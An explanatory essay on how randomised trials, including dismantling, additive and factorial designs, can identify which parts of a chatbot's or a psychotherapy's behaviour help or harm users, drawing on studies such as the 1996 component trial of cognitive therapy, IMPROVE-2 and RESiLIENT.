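# Which Parts of a Chatbot's Behaviour Help or Harm Its Users, and How Trials Can Tell

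## What it means to find the active ingredient of a conversation

An active ingredient of a treatment is a part of it that changes how people fare. Psychotherapy researchers borrowed the term from pharmacy and have spent decades trying to find out which parts of talking treatments are active ingredients. The same question now arises for AI chatbots. People bring distress and loneliness to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and to mental health apps, and some feel better afterwards while others feel worse. Experts interviewed for *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) wanted every such tool to state its active ingredients, and thought a tool that could not do so was risky. These ingredients are hard to identify because a conversation delivers all its parts at once.

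Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that a colleague has presented her work as his own and that she feels like quitting. The chatbot answers: "That is infuriating, and you have every right to be angry. He took credit for something you built. You told me in March how hard you were working on it, so no wonder you want to leave. Before you decide, write down what happened while it is fresh, and ask your manager for half an hour. What would you want her to know first?" The reply is warm, affirms her anger and takes her side without having heard her colleague's. It restates her situation, uses a memory of an earlier conversation, gives advice and ends with a question. She may also read its length as a sign of effort.

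Real replies are about as crowded. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted supportive language into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing and advising, and had people mark them phrase by phrase in answers to 101 Reddit posts. The average reply from each of three language models held a little over five different tactics. Those models are old now, but the tactics travelled together in an instructive way: GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in every single reply, advised in 96 per cent and validated in 90 per cent. Nobody could learn from those replies what paraphrasing does for a reader, since there is no reply without it to compare. (The closing question in the invented example is less typical. None of the three models asked one in more than about a ninth of its replies.)

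Another ingredient is the user's belief about who is speaking, which lies outside the text itself. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated medical advice as more empathetic when it was labelled "human" than when it was labelled "AI", with a standardised effect size (d) of 0.27. This is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a random reader from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 58 times in 100.

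### Why a trial of the whole package leaves the cause open

The usual way to test a chatbot is to give it to a random half of the volunteers and put the rest on a waiting list. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them estimates the total effect of having the chatbot, but not how much each part of it contributed. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* (Lundh, Petersson and Wolgast, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary "ABC therapy" that beats a waiting list. The trial found only that ABC therapy, as these therapists gave it to these patients, reduced depression. The broader claims that ABC therapy reduces depression, or that psychotherapy does, go beyond that finding. The result would fit equally well with the idea that talking to any supportive person helps, or that going through any credible procedure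 does.

Rival explanations for a chatbot's effect would include writing about one's troubles every evening and expecting to feel better. An active control, which gives the comparison group something plausible to do, rules out some of these explanations, while a waiting list rules out almost none. Yet *Towards person-centered care in global mental health* (Papola and Patel, 2025) finds that nearly all trials of psychosocial treatments use inactive comparisons.

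Without a comparison group, researchers cannot estimate even a chatbot's total effect. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot trained for mental health. Depression fell by d = 0.93 within ten weeks, but an unknown number of these people would have improved anyway. Users who reported a good working alliance early on did better. A working alliance is the bond between helper and client and their agreement on goals and tasks. With a chatbot, it might mean that the user trusts it and thinks its exercises are worth doing.

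A correlation between alliance and recovery does not show that the alliance helped. Hopeful people may be more likely both to take to the chatbot and to recover. Hope would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together even if neither affects the other. Early relief might also make people like the chatbot, in which case improvement would strengthen the alliance rather than the other way round. Comparing users who received a lot of some technique with users who received little would not solve the problem, because this chatbot gave more clinical content to people with more severe symptoms, so the comparison would largely be between sicker and healthier people.

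### Components, mechanisms and the people they act on

A component is something that a designer could remove, add or set at a chosen strength, such as the chatbot's memory of March. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) distinguishes components from mechanisms, the processes of change through which components have their effects. Its example is behavioural activation, in which depressed people plan and carry out worthwhile activities. Even if a trial established that this therapy works, it might work by changing what people think rather than what they do.

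A mediator is a measurable candidate for such a process. The treatment changes the mediator, which in turn changes the outcome. For example, a chatbot's paraphrasing might lower a user's distress by making the user feel understood. A moderator is a characteristic, usually of the user, that alters the size or direction of an effect. Advice to confront her manager may help a woman if the manager is fair but hurt her if the manager is vindictive.

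One component can also change the effect of another. The main effect of memory is its effect averaged over the settings of all the other components. Its interaction with another component is the amount by which its effect changes when that component is present. If memory comforts people when the chatbot is warm and unsettles them when it is cold, its main effect could be close to zero even though it matters in both cases. The main effect also depends on how often each combination of the other components occurs. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) treats a text as a set of features, each present or absent, and averages the effect of one over the values of the rest. If a feature interacts with advice, its average effect in a trial where half the replies contained advice may not hold for a product that always gives advice.

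### Four ways of looking inside the package

A dismantling trial compares the full treatment with the same treatment minus one or more components, to test whether it works less well without them. In machine learning, such a removal is usually called ablation. For example, half the users might be randomly assigned a chatbot with memory and the other half the same chatbot without it. A difference in outcomes would be strong evidence that memory has an effect, because assignment was random and only the memory changed. But it would show the effect of memory only in combination with the chatbot's remaining features. A null result may mean only that the trial was too small. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, put the smallest difference that matters to depressed patients at roughly d = 0.24, and detecting it takes about 274 people in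 each group.

An additive trial tests whether adding a component to an existing treatment improves it. A company with a working product faces this question when it considers a new feature. The arms may look just like those of a dismantling trial, but the practical risk is different because an added exercise usually also adds time, and the extra time may be what helps.

Factorial trials vary two or more components independently. If memory, advice and warmth can each be switched on or off, there are eight versions of the chatbot, and each user gets one at random. Researchers can then estimate each component's average effect and whether one component strengthens or weakens the effect of another, which they can't learn by removing a single component.

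Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how a treatment produces its effect. The researcher measures a supposed mediator, such as feeling understood, during the treatment, checks that the treatment changed it and that it moved with the outcome, and then estimates how far the treatment's effect shrinks once the mediator is taken into account. Because the trial randomises users to a chatbot but not to feeling understood, a confounder can still link that feeling to recovery. Cuijpers and colleagues therefore also ask for evidence that the mediator changed before the outcome did, that more of it brought more improvement, and that manipulating it directly has the same result.

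### The dispute over common and specific factors

Psychotherapists have argued over active ingredients since at least 1936, when Saul Rosenzweig observed that rival therapies seemed to work equally well and suggested that they worked because of what they had in common. Common factors are features of nearly all therapies, such as a warm relationship, hope and a convincing rationale. Specific factors are techniques that belong to a particular therapy, such as challenging negative thoughts. A chatbot's kindness and its plausible explanation of why the user feels bad would be common factors, while a worksheet for testing gloomy predictions would be a specific factor.

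The psychologist Bruce Wampold is the leading advocate of common factors. In *Expanding the Lens of Evidence-Based Practice in Psychotherapy*, Laska, Gurman and Wampold (2014) argue that therapy needs an emotionally charged bond, a confiding setting, a psychological explanation of the distress that the patient accepts, and a set of procedures that lead the patient to do something helpful. On this view, techniques are necessary, but any credible set should work. In support, Wampold and Imel (2015), in *What Do We Know about Psychotherapy?*, cite dismantling studies, in which treatments worked as well as before after researchers removed the specific ingredients.

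Laska and colleagues also object to the "supportive counselling" that trials often use as a comparison when testing a technique. In one trial for people traumatised by road accidents, the supportive therapists gave little advice and took care not to encourage any driving. Outperforming such a weakened comparison doesn't show that a technique works better than the common factors. The same objection applies to chatbot trials, where researchers could easily build a "warm" control that gives no useful help.

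Defenders of specific techniques grant that every therapy contains an alliance and raises expectations, but they hold that effective treatments also contain procedures aimed at the particular disorder, and that these procedures matter. DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005), in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument*, name four disorders for which one therapy has repeatedly beaten a plausible alternative. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, that therapy is exposure to the feared situation while the patient refrains from the usual ritual. They compare ties between therapies to ties between antidepressants. Older drugs thought to act on norepinephrine and newer ones that act on serotonin do about equally well on average, and hardly anyone infers that both work through a shared ingredient.

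That last argument seems right, and Wampold largely accepts it. In the later commentary *The Old World*, Wampold denies ever having claimed that equal outcomes prove the case for common factors, and says that a believable treatment and an interpersonally skilled clinician are both essential. Many of the findings of equal outcomes are also weak evidence. Cuijpers and colleagues report that trials comparing cognitive behavioural therapy for depression with another therapy had 52 patients on average, enough to detect only a difference of d = 0.79 or larger. They conclude that no common or specific factor has yet been proven to be a working mechanism.

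One obstacle to settling the matter has been practical. Laska and colleagues quote two defenders of specific treatments, Chambless and Crits-Christoph, who wrote in 2006 that the treatment method was the only aspect of therapy an experimenter could manipulate. But a chatbot's developer can change its warmth about as readily as its technique.

### When the label does not fit the difference

It is difficult to change a chatbot's warmth without changing anything else. Construct validity is the degree to which the name researchers give a cause fits what actually differed between their conditions. A trial can lack it even if its randomisation is flawless. For example, a trial might compare a chatbot instructed to be empathetic with one instructed to be neutral. The empathetic one will perhaps write more, agree more readily and correct the user less. If its users fare better, the cause could be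 empathy, longer answers or more agreement.

It is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, changed single features of generated text by adjusting a model's internal activations, and they warn that such changes are rarely "surgical" and will probably disturb related features. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes between the natural effect of a feature and its isolated effect. Optimistic writing tends to express positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism includes some of the effect of positive emotion, while the isolated effect leaves it out. A company deciding whether to release a warmer chatbot needs to know the natural effect, since its users will get whatever comes with the warmth, but finding out which behaviour is responsible requires the isolated effect.

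The usual safeguard is a manipulation check, which measures whether the behaviour meant to differ between conditions did differ. Researchers also need to check whether anything else differed. Lundh and colleagues list other differences that can arise between two therapies, including the number of sessions, the credibility of the rationale and the researchers' preference for one side. In a chatbot trial, researchers would want to compare at least reply length, minutes of use, amount of advice and how often the chatbot agrees with the user.

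### No benefit, a missed benefit, and harm

In a trial result, "worse" can mean several things, depending on the comparison group. Imagine a depression questionnaire on which everyone starts at 15 and lower scores are better. After a month, people on a waiting list average 13, because some low moods lift by themselves, and people who worked through a structured self-help course average 9. If chatbot users also average 13, the chatbot has shown no benefit over waiting, and someone who would otherwise have taken the course has missed four points of improvement. If chatbot users average 14, the chatbot has done absolute harm, because they are a point worse off than they would have been with nothing, even though they feel better than when they started.

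Without the waiting list, a trial would find that chatbot users did worse than people who took the course whether the chatbot was useless or harmful, so it could not tell which was true. Before-and-after scores can't replace the waiting list, because a user who improved might have improved more without the chatbot, and one who declined might have declined further.

The same distinctions apply to components, which Watkins and Newbold divide into active, inert and iatrogenic (harmful) ones. An inert component may still leave users worse off if, for example, ten minutes of reassurance replace ten minutes of a useful exercise. A harmful component can also go unnoticed in a chatbot that does good overall. The woman with the thieving colleague may be helped by the advice to write things down and harmed by the ready agreement that she has every reason to leave, but measuring the average effect of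 the whole reply would show only the net result.

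## The 1996 trial that took cognitive therapy for depression apart

Cognitive therapy for depression combines several techniques. In a 1979 treatment manual, the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and three co-authors held that changing a patient's core beliefs, or schemas, is what relieves depression. Suppose a man spends his weekends in bed and turns down invitations. When a friend phones, he immediately thinks that she is only being polite. Cognitive therapists call this an automatic thought. On Beck's theory, it comes from a core belief such as "nobody could like me", through which the man has interpreted other people for years. The therapist encourages him to get up and see his friends, teaches him to check his automatic thoughts against the evidence, and helps him revise the core belief.

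Jacobson and Dobson (1996), in *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*, tested this claim by randomly assigning 150 outpatients with major depression to three versions of the therapy. One group received only behavioural activation, which means planning worthwhile activities. A second also learned to examine their automatic thoughts. The third received the full treatment, which added work on core beliefs. If Beck was right, the full treatment should have worked best. If becoming active lifts depression, or if patients mainly need skills for coping with bad moments, a smaller version should have worked as well.

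The full treatment did no better than either of the smaller ones, at the end of therapy or six months later. Jacobson later reported that, over two years, activation alone had prevented relapse just as well as the full treatment. Poor or half-hearted delivery of the full treatment probably doesn't explain these results, because the same four experienced cognitive therapists gave all three treatments and kept closely to the instructions for each, and any bias they had was towards the full version.

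Patients who received only activation also changed their negative thinking as much as those whose therapists worked on it directly. Their attributional style, meaning how they habitually explained what happened to them, changed as much too. So activation may work by changing how people think. For example, a man who enjoys an evening with friends may stop believing that nobody likes him, even if no therapist has discussed the belief with him. But the results count against the claim that a therapist has to confront negative thinking directly to change it.

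The trial revived interest in behavioural treatments, and Jacobson's group went on to develop activation as a stand-alone therapy. Activation may be all that cognitive therapy needs, as many people came to believe, but the trial was too small to establish this, and every group in it received activation.

### How small a difference 50 patients can reveal

Whether a trial can detect a difference depends on how large the difference is and how many people take part. Even if two treatments are equally good, chance will make one group's average a little better than the other's. With n patients in each group, the typical size of this chance difference (its standard error) is √(2/n) standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in 5 per cent of trials of equally good treatments.

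A real difference also has to survive chance, which will sometimes shrink it below that threshold. For a trial to reach significance 80 per cent of the time, a common target known as 80 per cent power, the true difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting d = 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of d = 0.5 therefore takes 63 patients per group, and detecting one of d = 0.2 takes about 392. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of patients needed. With about 50 per group, the 1996 trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.56 or more.

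*Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) cites an average advantage of 0.48 for an entire active treatment over a placebo. The 1996 trial would have been reasonably sure to detect a benefit from the cognitive techniques only if they added more than that to activation. If they really added 0.24, which Cuijpers and colleagues regard as roughly the smallest benefit that matters to depressed patients, a trial of this size would have detected it less than a quarter of the time.

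Bell and colleagues calculated that the full treatment did worse than the two smaller ones by d = 0.06 on average, with a standard error of 0.20. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.45 in favour of the smaller treatments to 0.33 in favour of the full one. A very large benefit from the cognitive techniques looks unlikely, but they could still add a worthwhile one. In *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation*, Driessen, Cohen and colleagues (2022), including Dobson, call the trial underpowered to detect small effects.

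### What pooling the small trials added

One remedy for small trials is to combine them. Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, pooled the dismantling and additive trials that four journals had published in the 1990s, including the 1996 trial. Across 27 comparisons, the treatments with more components did slightly worse, by d = 0.20, although the confidence interval ran from 0.54 worse to 0.15 better. They concluded that the ingredients therapists consider important do not cause the benefits of therapy. They also argued that the results varied no more than chance would produce, so an occasional trial favouring some ingredient was probably a fluke.

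I think this goes further than the evidence allows.

Several of the trials contributed two or more comparisons that shared a group of patients, so those patients counted more than once. When Bell and colleagues averaged the comparisons within each trial, the deficit shrank from 0.20 to 0.08. Even if both groups in a component trial improved equally, that would not show that common factors produce the benefit, because both groups receive specific techniques. Bell and colleagues compare this to cancer treatment. If chemotherapy and radiation together worked no better than either alone, nobody would infer that the benefit came from something other than the treatments themselves.

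Their own analysis covered 66 trials and 3,244 people, with problems ranging from depression to tension headaches. In the 30 dismantling trials, removing a component made almost no difference (d = 0.01, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.12). In the additive trials, an extra component improved the treated problem, with d = 0.14 at the end of therapy and 0.28 at follow-up, most often six months later. Extra time with the therapist does not seem to explain this improvement. Most of the additive trials gave both groups the same number of sessions, and their benefit at the end of therapy was the same as in the trials that added sessions.

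It is odd that adding a component helps when removing one does no harm. Part of the explanation may be that researchers add techniques they believe in and remove ones they suspect are useless. Ten of the dismantling trials removed the eye movements from EMDR, a trauma therapy in which patients move their eyes from side to side while recalling a distressing memory. Many of the researchers who ran those trials seem to have wanted to debunk the eye movements. But the other 20 dismantling trials also averaged 0.01, so the EMDR trials alone can't explain the gap.

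The timing of measurement can matter too. In one small trial for bulimia, behaviour therapy alone looked slightly better at the end of treatment than behaviour therapy with cognitive techniques added. Six months later, 69 per cent of the patients given both had fully recovered, compared with 38 per cent of those given behaviour therapy alone. With 13 people in each group, this difference may be due to chance, but a trial that stopped at the end of treatment would have missed it.

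Pooling also averages useful components with useless ones, so pooled results are little help in judging any one technique. By the start of 2016, researchers had published 16 usable component trials for adult depression, containing 22 comparisons and testing 15 components. The fuller treatments did better by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.39. But the groups averaged only 26 patients, and 13 of the comparisons could reliably detect only a difference larger than one standard deviation. Just one trial came close to the size needed to detect a difference of 0.24. It added training in emotion regulation to cognitive behavioural therapy and found a benefit, although its lead author had written the training manual.

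In three of the comparisons, patients did worse by 0.46 when activation was removed from cognitive behavioural therapy. This fits with activation being an active ingredient, but the trials were at considerable risk of bias and the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.01. Removing the cognitive techniques but keeping activation made a difference of only 0.06. If that were the true difference, distinguishing it from zero would take 956 trials of the same size. This evidence is too weak to settle the dispute over common and specific factors.

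### Testing whether the simpler treatment is good enough

A trial that finds no difference between two treatments has not shown that they are equivalent. A trial with five patients in each group would almost never find a difference, whatever it compared. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall within that margin in both directions. To show only that a simpler treatment is not appreciably worse, they can run a non-inferiority trial, which checks the margin on one side.

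*Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* (Richards, Ekers and colleagues, 2016) reports such a trial with 440 depressed adults in Devon, Durham and Leeds. The researchers measured depression a year later with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where lower scores are better. Earlier trials had found that activation beat control conditions by an average of 3.8 points. Richards and colleagues set the margin at half this figure, 1.9 points.

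Both groups started at between 17 and 18 points and averaged 8.4 after a year, by which time about two-thirds of the patients in each had recovered. The estimated difference was 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 1.5, so activation met the test. The interval excludes differences of more than about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual scores, a much more precise result than the 1996 trial could give.

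The margin is debatable, because a treatment could lose almost half of activation's advantage over the control conditions and still count as non-inferior. The actual result was better, since even the unfavourable end of the interval would mean losing only about a third of it.

Skipped sessions can also bias a non-inferiority trial towards concluding that neither treatment is worse, because they make the two treatments more alike in practice. In an ordinary trial, the same problem makes it harder to show that one treatment is better. Richards and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the patients who had attended at least eight sessions, and again found no difference (0.0 points, from −1.5 to 1.6). Missing data are a more serious worry, because 21 per cent of the activation group and 14 per cent of the other group had no score at one year. Filling in the missing scores with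 statistical estimates did not change the conclusion.

However, this was not a pure dismantling trial, because the staff differed as well as the treatment. Junior mental health workers with no professional training in therapy delivered the activation, while accredited therapists with a postgraduate diploma delivered the cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). That makes the result more useful to a health service, since activation cost about £975 per patient, against £1,235 for CBT. But it also makes it harder to tell which parts of the therapy work. If activation were the better technique and the junior workers were less skilled, the two differences could have cancelled out.

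Some patients could also do better with one treatment than the other even when the average results are equal. One trial found that people with more severe depression benefited more from activation, but Driessen and colleagues note that two others, including the one by Richards and colleagues, did not. Driessen and colleagues planned to combine individual patients' records from many trials, because single trials are usually too small to show who benefits from which treatment.

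### What removing a part does to the rest

Even a very large dismantling trial can mislead if removing one component changes how therapists deliver the others. In 20 of the 22 depression comparisons, both versions of the therapy had the same number of sessions. A therapist who no longer works on thoughts then has more time for activation, so the trial compares more activation with less activation plus some cognitive work. If the two versions work equally well, the cognitive work might be useless, or it might be just as useful as the activation it displaced. Similarly, a chatbot told to stop giving advice might offer more sympathy instead, and a trial would then measure the combined effect of both changes.

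The order of the components also matters. Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, argues that the 1996 results do not necessarily show that activation is the essential component of cognitive therapy. Patients tend to improve most in the early weeks, so whatever therapists do first is likely to look the most effective, and cognitive therapists commonly start with activation. If they had started with automatic thoughts, activation might have looked dispensable.

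The opposite error is also possible. If two components strengthen each other, removing one takes away its own effect and also weakens the other's. The full treatment may then do much better than the reduced one, and researchers may credit the removed component with a benefit that depended on both.

The trial was also limited because its three treatments were nested. Activation, work on automatic thoughts and work on core beliefs can each be present or absent, which makes eight possible combinations. Watkins and Newbold point out that Jacobson and Dobson tested only three, all of which included activation. The trial could therefore estimate what the work on thoughts adds for people already receiving activation, which statisticians call a simple effect. It could not estimate the main effect of that work or any effect of activation. A factorial trial would include the missing combinations.

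Suppose that work on automatic thoughts lowers depression by four points in people who receive no activation, but has no effect in people who do, because becoming active has already changed how they think. A trial in which everyone received activation would find no benefit from the work on thoughts. The main effect of that work, averaged equally over people with and without activation, would be two points. For a patient too ill to leave the house or do most of the activities a therapist might suggest, the relevant figure would be closer to four.

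## Testing many components at once in online therapy

In the simplest factorial trial, called 2 by 2, researchers switch two components on or off independently, so a quarter of the participants get neither, a quarter get only the first, a quarter get only the second and a quarter get both. Suppose component A is planning activities and component B is checking negative thoughts, and the four groups improve by these numbers of points on a depression questionnaire:

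| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2 | 3 |
| With A | 5 | 6 |

The main effect of A is the average improvement of the two groups that had it, minus the average of the two that did not: (5 + 6)/2 − (2 + 3)/2 = 3. For B, the same calculation gives (3 + 6)/2 − (2 + 5)/2 = 1. The interaction is B's effect in people who have A, minus its effect in people who do not: (6 − 5) − (3 − 2) = 0, so checking thoughts adds one point whether or not people also plan activities.

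Now suppose that the people who get both improve by 9 points instead of 6. B then adds 4 points for people who plan activities and 1 point for people who do not, so the interaction is 3. Its main effect is 2.5, halfway between the two. A dismantling trial that removed B from the full package would find a loss of 4 points, and one that removed A would find a loss of 6. Adding these losses together would credit the two components with 10 points, although the full package does only 7 points better than neither. A company should expect 4 points from adding B if its app already includes A, and 1 point if its app has neither.

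### Why interactions need larger trials

Detecting a difference of d = 0.2 requires 392 people per group, or 784 in all. In a 2 by 2 trial of that size, researchers can compare the 392 people who had component A with the 392 who did not, then regroup the same 784 people to compare those with and without component B. B does not distort the first comparison, because half of the people in each group have it. Two separate trials would need twice as many people. Adding more components does not raise the number needed for the main effects, because every participant is still included in each comparison.

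Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. If N people take part and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of each half of the sample has a variance of 2σ²/N. A main effect is the difference between two such independent averages, so their variances add up to 4σ²/N. An interaction is a difference between two differences and combines the averages of all four groups. Each group contains a quarter of the people, so its average has a variance of 4σ²/N, and the interaction has a variance of 16σ²/N. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times the sample, or about 3,136 people to detect an interaction of 0.2. Detecting one half that size would take four times that number. Some statisticians define an interaction as half the difference between differences, but this halves both the standard error and the effect to be detected,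 so the required sample stays the same.

### Seven components in 32 versions

*Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (Watkins, Newbold and colleagues, 2023) reports IMPROVE-2, a trial that used this approach to vary seven components of an online course for 767 adults in England. Three were the familiar techniques of scheduling activities, challenging negative thoughts, and relaxation. Functional analysis taught people to notice what set off habits such as brooding and to plan a different response. Concreteness training had them go over upsetting events in specific detail instead of drawing sweeping conclusions. Absorption training helped them become immersed in what they were doing, and self-compassion training helped them treat themselves more kindly. Each module took about an hour, followed by a week or two of practice and written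 feedback from a therapist.

Depression fell by an average of 7.8 points on the PHQ-9 by the end of treatment and by 8.6 at the six-month follow-up. But only one of the seven components, absorption training, had a detectable main effect, and only at six months, when people who had received it scored 0.54 points lower than those who had not (90 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.97). At the end of treatment they had scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

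Watkins and colleagues describe these figures as differences in score, but the figures may be only half those differences. The analysis coded a component's presence as +1 and its absence as −1, so each coefficient is half the difference between presence and absence. The published figures have confidence intervals about as narrow as the one for the average change in the whole sample, whereas the interval for a difference between two halves of the sample should be about twice as wide. If the published figures are coefficients, the effect of absorption training was about 1.1 points, which is still less than a fifth of a standard deviation, taking 6 points as typical for this questionnaire.

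The result for absorption training is tentative and needs follow-up. It was measured at six months, but the trial's protocol, *Implementing multifactorial psychotherapy research in online virtual environments (IMPROVE-2)* (Watkins, Newbold and colleagues, 2016), named depression at 12 weeks as the main outcome. The protocol also set the significance threshold at 10 per cent instead of the usual 5, to avoid discarding components that might work. Even if none of the seven components had any effect, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one producing a six-month result this far from zero. A third of the participants did not complete the six-month follow-up.

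Watkins and colleagues conclude that people probably improved through spontaneous recovery, hope, and features that all the modules shared. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because every participant received at least one component, and most received three or four, which left no group to show how people would have fared without the course. A factorial trial also can't measure the effect of an ingredient present in every version. For example, each module ended with a plan for using the new technique in daily life, so the trial could not show whether planning helped.

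Each component also added a module to the course. Versions with relaxation, for example, averaged four modules, while versions without it averaged three. A positive result could therefore have come from the extra hour or the extra message from a therapist rather than from the component itself. The mostly null results are more striking because every component had this advantage.

### What a fractional design gives up

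Seven components that can each be present or absent make 2⁷ = 128 versions of a course. Watkins and colleagues judged this too many to program and used 32, chosen so that each component appeared in exactly half of them. This kind of design, called a fractional factorial, reduces the number of versions researchers have to build but not the number of participants they need. Its drawback is that researchers cannot tell certain effects apart.

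A trial with three components, A, B and C, can show the problem. Suppose it tests only four of the eight possible versions: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. Suppose also that A is useless, and that B and C do nothing separately but produce four points of improvement when combined. Only the people who get all three improve. The two versions with A average two points of improvement and the two without it average none, so A looks effective. This happens because B and C are either both present or both absent in the versions with A, while each version without A has just one of them. The comparison therefore mixes A's own effect with the interaction between B and C. Statisticians call two effects mixed in this way "aliased".

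The 32 versions in IMPROVE-2 avoid that mixture because they alias each main effect only with interactions among three or more components. Absorption training, for example, is aliased with the interaction of relaxation, activity scheduling and thought challenging. Every version with absorption training contained one or all three of those components, and every version without it contained none or two. Any interaction among the three would therefore have been counted as part of the effect of absorption training. Watkins and Newbold consider interactions this complicated very likely to be negligible. That assumption is reasonable, but it can't be checked with these 32 versions alone.

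### Five skills and three control groups

*Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (Furukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, RESiLIENT, with 3,936 adults whose symptoms fell short of major depression. Their average PHQ-9 score was 8.1 at the start. The app could teach five skills: behavioural activation, cognitive restructuring (checking and correcting negative thoughts), problem solving, assertion training (stating one's wishes without hurting others) and behaviour therapy for insomnia.

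The researchers ran four 2 by 2 trials rather than testing every combination of skills. Each trial paired activation with one of the other skills, and all four used the same activation-only group and the same control group. The researchers centred the design on activation because earlier evidence suggested that it was the most effective skill. As a result, the trial provides no evidence about combinations without activation, such as problem solving with assertion training.

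The trial also had three control groups. One waited six weeks for treatment and was the planned comparison for the main analysis. Another received information on exercise, nutrition and dental health. The third, called self-check, filled in the PHQ-9 every week and received encouraging emails, but learned no skill. For each skill, the table gives the reduction in depression at six weeks in standard deviations, first as a main effect and then for people who learned only that skill.

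| Skill | Main effect, using the waiting group | Skill alone, against waiting | Skill alone, against health information | Skill alone, against self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Problem solving | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Assertion training | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Behaviour therapy for insomnia | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

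All these effects were statistically significant, and 97 per cent of the participants completed the six-week questionnaire, so missing data are unlikely to explain them. But the benefit of a skill looks two or three times as large against a waiting list as against self-check, partly because the app's users also had weekly questionnaires and encouragement, and perhaps higher hopes. Waiting may also have kept people from improving. The waiting group did worse than the health-information group by 0.17, even though general advice about diet and teeth would not be expected to treat depression. Furukawa and colleagues conclude that trials meant to confirm a treatment's benefit should not use waiting lists.

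For anxiety, insomnia and wellbeing, health information is a stricter comparison than self-check, because that group did best of the three control groups on those outcomes. Answering the same depression questions each week may lower people's scores on that questionnaire without doing much else for them. None of the skills improved wellbeing more than health information did, and only the two groups taught the sleep skill slept better than the health-information group. Common factors alone are unlikely to explain the sleep result, since hope and encouragement should have helped people's sleep whichever skill they were learning.

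The interactions between components were large. In the trial of activation and cognitive restructuring, PHQ-9 scores fell by 0.65 points in the waiting group, 2.86 with activation, 2.48 with restructuring and 2.82 with both. Restructuring alone therefore lowered scores by 1.8 points more than waiting, but adding it to activation brought no further improvement. The same pattern could have hidden a benefit of cognitive work in the 1996 dismantling trial.

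Furukawa and colleagues attribute this to the non-specific benefits of using the app. Learning a first skill already brings self-monitoring, emails and the expectation of improvement, so a second skill can't add them again. This must be part of the explanation, but the overlap did not disappear when they used self-check as the control. Compared with that group, activation with insomnia therapy had an effect of 0.22, slightly less than either skill alone. People may have expected more from lessons than from a weekly questionnaire, in which case using self-check as the control did not remove all the non-specific benefit. Those learning two skills also had less time to practise each, because the second did not begin until the third chapter of the course. After 26 weeks, people who had learned two skills were ahead of those who had learned one by a slight 0.08 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.16).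 This is consistent with a second skill taking longer to help, although the researchers added this analysis afterwards.

Overlap between skills could also explain why RESiLIENT and IMPROVE-2 got different results. Most people in IMPROVE-2 had several components, so its main effects largely measured the effect of adding one component to two or three others. A fourth skill may add almost nothing even if the first helped a good deal. However, IMPROVE-2 also differed from RESiLIENT in enrolling people with more severe depression and giving them support from a therapist, which might have helped them whichever modules they received.

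### Components of a single session and of a chatbot

Researchers have to decide how finely to divide a treatment. *Identifying the Active Ingredients of a Behavioral-Activation-Based Digital Single-Session Intervention* reports a trial that divided one short online session into education about depression, testimonials and an action plan. The researchers randomly assigned 889 people to the eight possible combinations. Only the action plan had a significant main effect on depression, of 0.18 standard deviations after two weeks and 0.12 after eight.

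These effects are small, but they suggest that making a plan itself helps, which IMPROVE-2 could not test because all its modules included planning. A trial of this size can reliably detect main effects of about 0.19 or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the other two parts, education and testimonials. People who found the session credible and expected to improve also had larger reductions in depression, but the researchers did not randomise those beliefs, so a confounder could explain the link.

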